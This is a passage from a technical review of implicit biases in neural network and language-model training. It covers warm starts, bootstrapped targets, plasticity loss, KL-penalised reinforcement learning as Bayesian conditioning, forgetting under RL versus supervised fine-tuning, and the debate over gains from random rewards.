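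*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares networks trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from random weights. The added data came from the same source as the first half. Both kinds of network fit the training images, but the "warm-started" ones did worse on new images. With plain SGD, a ResNet got 51.7 per cent right after a warm start and 56.2 per cent after a random one. With Adam, the figures were 74.4 and 78.0 per cent. A few passes through the first half were enough to lower accuracy on new images. For logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in, warm-starting lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

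One explanation is that networks keep "legacy features", the aspects of the input they learned to detect early on, if these are useful enough for the later data. In a test of this from the same study as the table, networks were trained on partly corrupted data and then on the correct data, with the amount of corruption varied. When the early features supported only about 30 per cent accuracy on the correct data, the final network's performance hardly suffered. When they supported about 60 per cent, test accuracy dropped markedly. A simple loss of the ability to learn would not explain this, because the worst early training would then have done the most harm. Mediocre features did more lasting damage than useless ones because later training was less likely to replace them.

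Changing data therefore also undermines the condition of random starting weights, because the earlier data have already shaped the weights by the time the final data arrive. But most of the bias towards functions that generalise remained in these experiments. Even the worst group classified 76.6 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

### Bootstrapped targets

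Much of the evidence from reinforcement learning comes from methods that learn values, which are predictions of future return. In Q-learning, the network's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training moves it towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Using the network's own estimate in the target is called bootstrapping, and learning from the gap between the target and the current estimate is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Plain REINFORCE does neither, because it uses the returns that the agent actually received. Actor-critic methods such as PPO usually combine a policy gradient for the actor with bootstrapped estimates from the critic, so they can suffer from changing data and from bootstrapping at once.

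Bootstrapping introduces an implicit bias even when the data never change. In *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) built a problem with two recorded transitions and two weights. Two weight settings fit the data perfectly, so randomly sampling weights that fit the data would include both. Q-learning normally uses a "semi-gradient", which ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes the target. Under training with the full gradient, the weights settled at one of the solutions. After Yin and colleagues switched to the semi-gradient, the weights left that solution and moved to the other, although the loss rose on the way. A small neural network behaved similarly.

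In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found a bias that looks like simplification. They measured the effective rank of a value network's last hidden layer, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary from state to state. In networks trained on fixed recordings of Atari games, only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions remained active. As the rank fell, the policies generally got worse and the networks became less able to fit new targets.

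Their analysis suggests why. Each round of Q-learning fits the network to the rewards plus a discounted version of its own previous predictions. If a round passes on a pattern at a fraction $s$ of its strength, repeated rounds give that pattern a total weight of

$$1 + s + s^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-s} .$$

After one round, every pattern has a weight of 1. After many rounds, a pattern with $s = 0.9$ has a weight of 10, while one with $s = 0.1$ has a weight of only 1.1, so a few patterns come to dominate.

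Two control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the rank collapse. Rank still collapsed when Kumar and colleagues reinitialised the network at the start of each round, so the collapse didn't depend on old weights. It disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. REINFORCE also uses actual returns, so this kind of rank collapse is not evidence about it.

Bootstrapping also changes which patterns a learner picks up first. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) splits a table of values into components that vary more or less smoothly from one state to the next. Under TD learning, the error in each component shrinks at a rate of $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 for a component that is the same in every state and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these rates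 are 0.01 and 1.99, so the sign-flipping component converges 199 times as fast. Learning from actual returns would give both components the same rate. Supervised networks tend to learn smooth patterns first, and TD learning pushes against that tendency.

To see the effect in neural networks, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions changed for other states. They call the approximate rank of the matrix of these changes the update rank. A high rank means each update mostly affects its own state, as in a lookup table. In Atari games with frequent rewards, TD-trained networks ended up generalising less between states than untrained ones. In Procgen games, a critic with its own network had a markedly higher update rank than the actors early in training, though the actors sometimes overtook it later.

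By update rank, policy-gradient networks look more like supervised networks than TD networks do. But update rank measures how far the effect of an update spreads, not how briefly the policy can be described. It also differs from the feature rank that Kumar and colleagues measured, which can fall under heavy training even if update rank rose earlier.

### The primacy bias

Agents that collect their own data can also struggle to unlearn what they learned first. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot and updated an SAC agent 100,000 times on them before resuming normal training. After almost a million further transitions, the agent still hadn't recovered.

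A bad policy also gathers bad data, so the data might have been the cause. To check this, Nikishin and colleagues took another SAC agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data was good enough to learn from and that the failing agent's own weights had kept it from learning.

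Their remedy was to periodically re-initialise some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. They tried it on SAC, on DrQ, which learns control from images, and on SPR, which plays Atari games. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Method | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 569 | 762 |
| SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 |

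Resets helped most when the agent updated often on the same data, more than doubling SAC's score at 32 updates per step. But all three methods use TD learning, and some of the gains came from resetting critics whose estimates had collapsed or diverged. These results show that early training can do lasting harm, but they can't separate the effect of changing data from that of bootstrapping.

### Plasticity and collapse in PPO

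A network's plasticity is its ability to learn from new data. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied it in PPO with ten rounds of training on small gridworlds. In one version, each round replaced the previous 100 levels with 100 new ones from the same distribution. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round from random weights. In another version, the old levels stayed available, and keeping the weights helped somewhat on the training levels but hurt performance on unseen ones, much like a warm start in supervised learning. The actor and critic shared most of their network, so bootstrapping in the critic's training may have contributed to these results.

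Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO with separate actor and critic networks. The actor's feature rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight versions of four simulated movement tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the movement tasks. In Phoenix, one of the Atari games, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed, so a failing critic did not cause the collapse. But the actor's updates still used the critic's estimates, so completely ruling out bootstrapping would require testing REINFORCE without a critic.

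PPO makes several passes over each batch of data before collecting the next, and more passes made the collapse happen earlier. The algorithm is supposed to prevent drastic changes by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved by more than, say, 20 per cent. But clipping applies to each state separately, while an update in one state can change the policy in others.

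Suppose a nearly collapsed network has one working feature, with value 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and chooses the first of two actions with probability $\sigma(d)$ in $x$ and $\sigma(2d)$ in $y$. Both probabilities are 0.5 at $d = 0$. If the first action is good in both states, clipping stops the updates from $y$ when the action's probability in $y$ reaches 0.6. Updates from $x$ continue until the probability in $x$ also reaches 0.6, at $d = 0.405$, which raises the probability in $y$ to 0.69, 38 per cent above its starting value. The fewer independent features a network has, the less clipping limits changes to its policy, and the resulting large changes can damage its features further.

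In the end, no unit in the actor's last hidden layer responds to the input, and the agent chooses actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. This policy has a very short description, but it is useless for any complex task, so a comparison with random networks that do the task well would exclude it. A drift towards simple policies therefore differs from a bias towards simple policies among those that work.

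*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) links plasticity loss in PPO to the policy's standard deviation, which sets how widely an agent varies its actions. Because the standard deviation also affects which data the agent collects, it is harder to treat plasticity as a property of the network alone.

### Whether resets and regularisation restore the supervised picture

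One could argue that these are faults in training methods, and that the supervised results hold once the faults are fixed. Some fixes work. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, a new network recovered normal test accuracy when trained to copy the damaged classifier's predictions on the training images. Since those predictions were about 99.8 per cent correct, this was nearly the same as training from scratch on the final data.

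*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied the same idea to PPO by periodically training a new network to imitate the current agent and replacing the agent with it. This improved average performance on unseen levels of six Procgen games, even though the ordinary PPO agents already used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. In Climber, performance improved on unseen levels but not on the training levels. Lyle and colleagues also found that copying a finished PPO policy into a new network improved generalisation in several games.

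Ash and Adams closed most of the warm-start gap with less computation, by shrinking all the weights and adding a little random noise before the new data arrived. Standard regularisation didn't close the gap. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed it, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little relation to the warm-start weights.

Normalisation had a narrower effect in PPO. Juliani and Ash found that layer normalisation prevented the loss of performance on training levels but did not reliably help on unseen ones. It helped on both when combined with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, or with continuously shrinking the weights and adding noise to them.

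The most successful of these fixes either reset the network to random weights or keep it closer to them. Their success supports the idea that a random start matters, and restoring that condition brings policy-gradient training closer to the supervised experiments. Their success isn't evidence that the resulting policies occur as often as they would under random sampling. A new network that copies an old policy also copies any early commitment to one of several equally good actions.

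These fixes are harder to use in language models, because resetting weights to random values would erase what the model has learned. Language models already use normalisation, but it does not seem to be enough to prevent plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, all with layer normalisation and weight decay. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

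Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The largest initially improved by more than 1.5 per cent, because the other languages helped it learn Vietnamese. Larger models thus lost plasticity later. Plasticity also fell when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so changing data can't be the only cause. These models learned to predict text, with no rewards or bootstrapping.

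*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found a primacy bias in models of up to a billion parameters, and larger models were again less affected. Mixing some of the later data into early training helped. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) supports regularisation as a partial remedy, though the multilingual models lost plasticity despite it.

Switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning can cause similar problems. According to *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), too much supervised fine-tuning makes a model hard to improve with reinforcement learning, because large gradients no longer produce useful changes. Its remedies are to blend the model's weights with those of the original model and to reset selected neurons. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) found that overfitting a single early batch also harms later fine-tuning,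 because the model then generates worse answers to learn from.

That last effect occurs only when the data depend on the learner. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) isolates this dependence by giving two copies of a language model the same rewards, but only one copy's answers determine those rewards. This difference changes how fast the copies learn afterwards, which suggests that the dependence itself has an effect, beyond any change in the rewards.

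*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and random starting weights in a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained with GRPO to give correct answers. In the pretraining data, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. Coverage, the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right, fell during GRPO when the classifier started from pretrained weights but not when it started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer GRPO took to learn the rare digits.

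They also checked how far reinforcement learning moves released language models from their starting points. For each model, they built a linear approximation of the effect of its weight changes, using only the starting model's gradients. The KL divergence from the actual model to this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with GRPO or a close relative, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The models also differed in their training data and starting points, so the training method alone may not explain the contrast. But the small divergences suggest that these reinforcement-learning runs mostly reused features the starting model already had.

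## Language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

A language model starts reinforcement learning with pretrained weights, so the prior over random networks, $P(f)$, no longer applies. Fine-tuning still has a Bayesian interpretation, but the prior is now a distribution over answers rather than functions: $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, the probability that the pretrained model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

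### Reward as evidence

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best policy for this objective is

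$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} ,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two steps. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_0(y) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms with $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z .$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

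This has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the right answer's weight rises from 0.1 to $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$ while the other answers keep a total weight of 0.9, so its probability becomes 45 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes 99.96 per cent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches conditioning, which means sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer. Right answers keep their original proportions relative to one another at every $\beta$, so the two right answers in the three-answer bandit would stay at two to one.

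*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the formula also applies to a model that acts over many steps. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes training on this objective as variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member.

Many training runs use no explicit penalty, but its absence may not matter much. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using the penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Müller and Cayci have a similar result for exact natural policy gradient, where stopping at time $t$ is equivalent to a penalty of strength $1/t$.

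### A prior over answers

The Oxford group's posterior, $P_B(f \mid S)$, is a distribution over whole networks, each of which gives an output for every input, whereas $\pi^*$ is a single policy that gives a distribution over answers to each prompt.

Suppose the starting model solves half of geometry problems by algebra and half by drawing a diagram, choosing at random each time, and both methods always work. On every problem, $\pi^*$ keeps the even split. A posterior over functions could give the same split on every problem but consist of two kinds of network, one that always uses algebra and one that always draws. Seeing how such a network solves one problem would reveal how it solves the rest. The formula for $\pi^*$ can't represent this connection between problems, because it treats each prompt separately. For the same reason, it doesn't specify how the model responds to prompts that weren't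 in training.

The initial policy $\pi_0$ favours answers that were likely given the pretraining text, not functions with short descriptions as such. If most of the worked solutions in that text use algebra, $\pi_0$ favours algebra, even for problems where a diagram would be simpler. A fine-tuned model may still have a simplicity bias, but it must come from pretraining or from how a change to the network's output on one prompt affects its output on others.

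### Forgetting and distance from the start

Training that stayed close to $\pi^*$ without an explicit penalty would be some evidence that policy gradient resembles Bayesian conditioning in this setting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that training does stay close. They started from a puzzle about forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four tasks, using many training settings for each. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, was fine-tuned separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, was trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for the language model and REINFORCE for the robot model, both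 with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost nothing on unrelated tests, while the supervised models had lost a lot, particularly after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods and settled on $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on the new task's prompts. To test it thoroughly, they built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 6. They trained the network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

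In the first stage, each digit was labelled with a random digit of the same parity, so the starting network should give each of the five correct labels a probability of roughly 0.2. One of the supervised data sets labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. If the starting probabilities were exactly 0.2, then $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ would be $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for a policy that learned the first of these data sets perfectly, $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$ for the second, and zero for a policy that kept all five labels equally likely. Of these three policies, the one furthest from the start also has the shortest description, so in this task a preference for staying close to the start conflicts with a preference for simplicity.

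On ParityMNIST, a single quadratic curve fitted to $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across both training methods ($R^2 = 0.96$). A fit to $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ accounted for 93 per cent, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent. For the language models, the fit to $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ accounted for 71 per cent.

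### The oracle and the four-way comparison

ParityMNIST is simple enough that one can calculate the error-free policy closest to the starting policy. For each picture, this policy takes the starting network's probabilities for the correct labels and rescales them to add up to one. Shenfeld and colleagues call it the oracle, and it is exactly the starting policy conditioned on success. The appendix to *RL's Razor* minimises $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, q)$, which is infinite for any $q$ that never errs, but the same policy minimises the part that depends on how $q$ divides its probability among correct labels.

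Supervised training on labels drawn from the oracle caused less forgetting than GRPO at the same accuracy. This supports the idea that distance from the starting policy matters more than the training method. It also suggests that GRPO did not reach the closest policy. If it had, it should have forgotten as little as the oracle-trained network, by the researchers' rule. So GRPO ended nearer the starting policy than training on arbitrary labels did, but not at the policy Bayesian conditioning would have produced.

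Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the shorter distance. The model generates its own training data, and it also learns from wrong answers by becoming less likely to give them. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
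|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current model | yes |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | current model | no |
| SimPO | other models | yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | another model | no |

The two methods that used the current model's answers reached the same accuracy with much smaller divergence and less forgetting. Wrong answers made little difference. This is good evidence that on-policy data keeps a model near its starting point. It makes sense because on-policy training can reinforce only the answers that the model samples, 64 per prompt in the GRPO runs, whereas supervised training on another model's answers can immediately make a very unlikely answer likely. But staying near the starting point is a weaker property than finding the closest policy.

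### What the theorem takes policy gradient to be

*RL's Razor* also contains a theorem for the stronger property. For right-or-wrong rewards, it states that policy gradient converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) ,$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always right and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent. This appears to contradict the exact softmax calculation for three answers, where ordinary policy gradient ended up always giving the first right answer instead of keeping the two-to-one split.

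The appendix resolves the conflict. There, "policy gradient" means repeating two operations:

1. Condition the current policy on success, by discarding its wrong answers and rescaling the rest.
2. Refit the policy to that distribution as closely as the set $\Pi$ allows.

If the model can adjust every answer's probability separately, the first round produces the starting policy conditioned on success and further rounds change nothing, so the theorem is trivially true. It has more content when $\Pi$ is a restricted set, in particular an exponential family, a class of distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters.

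In practice, policy gradient takes only one small step towards the refitted policy before sampling again, which changes the target. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that each step points along the gradient of the refitting problem. But a long series of unfinished refits can end at a different policy than completed refits would, as in the softmax example.

The appendix extends the result to imperfect refits, provided that their errors add up to a finite total. This extension fails in a simple case. Suppose conditioning gives two right answers in a ratio of two to one, but the first refit produces a ratio of nine to one. Its error, measured by the divergence that the refit should minimise, is 0.20. If every later refit is perfect, the total error is still finite, at 0.20, but the ratio stays at nine to one because each round conditions on the current policy rather than on $\pi_0$.

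An explicit KL penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model. Exact natural policy gradient doesn't need this pull because it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. For GRPO without a penalty, the evidence that the policy stays close to the starting model is experimental. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form an exponential family, which may prevent training from converging exactly to the closest optimal policy.

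### A competing explanation for forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in forgetting but explained it differently. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge, and Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers are combined to reach a target. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the gain on the task used for training, and the second is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

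| Target task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Their explanation uses the two orders of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the target $\pi^*$. Supervised training minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large if the policy gives very low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large if the policy often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. The first objective is called mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. One might expect mode-seeking training to forget more, since the policy can lose an old peak with little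 increase in the divergence.

Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves. The target had an old peak, representing existing abilities, and a new peak, representing the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve that began on the old peak, it lost more of its overlap with that peak under the mode-seeking objective, as is usually expected. By the time it covered 90 per cent of the new peak, the overlap had fallen by 0.70, compared with 0.64 under the supervised objective. They then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old peak and one that had to move to the new peak. The mode-seeking objective moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged, while the supervised objective also drew probability away from the first, and the overlap fell by 0.12. They argue that a pretrained language model resembles the two-curve policy because it already has many separate modes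 of behaviour.

The model is very simple, and its result depends on giving the policy a spare curve for the new task. Moving the new peak further away caused forgetting under reinforcement learning too. The link to mode-seeking also relies on the KL penalty, because the definition of $\pi^*$ requires a positive $\beta$. Yet removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in instruction-tuned Llama models. The experiments therefore support the claim that on-policy data reduces forgetting more strongly than the bell-curve explanation of why it does.

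In one of their comparisons, they had each starting model answer the training prompts five times and used the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning. Those answers are samples from the starting policy conditioned on success, the same distribution as the oracle that gave the best results on ParityMNIST. But the models fine-tuned this way forgot far more than those trained with GRPO. On the instruction task, the smallest Llama model ended at a divergence of 52.4 from its starting policy, compared with 2.6 under GRPO.

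The most likely reason is that the models never learned the distribution the samples came from. ParityMNIST has ten possible answers, but a language model can answer with any of an astronomical number of texts. Two passes over at most five texts per prompt can make those texts much more likely than they are under $\pi^*$. So a model may end far from the Bayesian answer even when its training data comes from exactly the right distribution. New data reduces the problem. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

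### Sparse updates and rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model's weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. A change to a few weights takes less information to describe, so this seemed to show a simplicity bias in the update itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding. Language models often store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that receives an update of 0.00001 rounds back to 0.02. Reinforcement learning made smaller updates, so it lost more of them this way. When they repeated the training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The changes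 also had full rank under every method, which means they weren't confined to a few directions in weight space.

### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards give a cleaner test of the Bayesian account. If a coin flip decides whether an answer earns 1 or 0, the reward is not evidence for any answer, so a Bayesian learner should keep its prior. The KL-penalised objective gives the same result. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the optimum is the policy with the smallest penalty, which is $\pi_0$.

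In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with no KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| An answer earned the reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
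| it matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward, even to one in a thousand, eventually gave similar gains. When no answer ever received a reward, the model didn't change. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

Training also changed how the Qwen model answered. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers included Python code, though it could not run the code and generated the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent. The formula for $\pi^*$ would produce this shift only if answers with code earned about $2.5\beta$ more than answers without, but on average they earned the same.

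If answers with and without code had each kept their accuracy, the shift toward code alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of code more directly by making Qwen begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Training amplified Qwen's existing tendency to use code, which happened to improve its score.

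### Three explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping. Without clipping, GRPO updates from random rewards that raise a token's probability would cancel on average with those that lower it (a token is a word or piece of a word). Once a token has become more than 20 per cent more likely than it was when the model generated the batch, clipping blocks updates that would raise its probability further but still allows those that lower it. Once it has become more than 20 per cent less likely, clipping allows only updates that raise its probability.

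A token with a starting probability of 0.02 can easily cross its upper limit of 0.024, but a token that starts at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore push the likely token back up but never down, so already likely tokens gain probability on average. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance. In the June 2025 version, they offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation.

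Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the gains come from memorization. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the problems without seeing the whole question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed none of the problems in a test published after the model's release. Evidently many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, often with solutions.

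The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. On MATH-500, part of the apparent gain also came from formatting. Before training, the model scored much higher without the standard chat formatting, and training with random rewards mostly brought it up to that level.

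Memory explains what the model could recall, but not why random rewards led the model to recall it, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues also rely on clipping. The arithmetic test doesn't isolate memory either, because it differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem and in how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, which affects how clipping works. Shao and colleagues reported results on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, where the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

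In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. Random rewards often improved the model without clipping, and adding clipping could make the results worse. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

That ratio is not decisive, because the ordinary part of the update points in a random direction each time. After $N$ updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about $17\sqrt{N}$, while a steady push of size 1 adds up to $N$. If clipping pushes steadily and the ratio is near its lower limit, the total effect of clipping matches that of the ordinary part after about 290 updates, which is within the length of these runs. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Both groups saw some of these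 runs improve, but Shao and colleagues attribute this to chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right. If $n$ of a group of $G$ answers are right, random rewards give the right answers less credit than correct rewards would, and the average shortfall is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G} .$$

With 16 answers, the shortfall is 4 if half are right, and 1.75 if 14 are right or only two are. In every case, it equals the whole credit that correct rewards would have given, so the average push towards right answers is zero. The calculation helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

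They also found the effect outside Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training without clipping broke down. They treat this as evidence against the memory explanation, but say that both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so memory may have contributed here too.

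As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations can also each be partly true, with memory and code supplying something useful that clipping or chance then amplifies.

For the comparison with Bayesian sampling, the dispute matters less than the fact that random rewards moved a policy a long way from $\pi_0$ although they gave no evidence for moving. Chen, Li and colleagues show that noise has a systematic effect even without clipping. They calculate that, for a choice between two answers, small random updates make the policy less random on average if the likelier answer has a probability below 82.4 per cent, and more random if it is above. With clipping, the Qwen model's answers became steadily less varied. These are implicit biases of the training method, and they act on whatever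 behaviour pretraining left in place, whether or not it is simple.

### Behaviour on other prompts

A fine-tuned model that stays very close to its starting model on the training prompts could in principle behave in any way on other prompts, because the divergence is measured only on the training prompts. Whether the closeness carries over to other prompts depends on how networks generalize, and the forgetting experiments are the main evidence that it does.

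Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities between paragraphs was unchanged, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised ones scored 0.56. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested conversation by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's answers with GPT-4's. Before fine-tuning, Llama's answers won 41.6 per cent of the time. After GRPO on one of the three target tasks, they won between 41.2 and 43.1 per cent of the time. After supervised training, the figure was 23.5 per cent for instructions, 11.6 per cent for general knowledge and zero for Countdown.

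But the size of the divergence doesn't reliably predict forgetting. Across the models, methods and tasks in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for only about 27 per cent of the variation. Supervised training of a small Qwen model on its own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0, yet the model lost 14 points on other tasks. GRPO training of a small Llama model on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6, and the model lost no points on other tasks. Part of the problem is that divergences from different tasks aren't comparable, since differences can add up over longer answers. Still, a small divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that little has changed elsewhere.

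A model could also score perfectly on every test of its old abilities and still fail to extend its new ones, because it learned a narrow trick that applies only to the training prompts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), cited by Chen, Razin and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar versions of a task, while supervised training tends to memorise. The logic-puzzle results of Ran-Milo and colleagues are consistent with the finding about reinforcement learning, provided that the training problems are not too easy.

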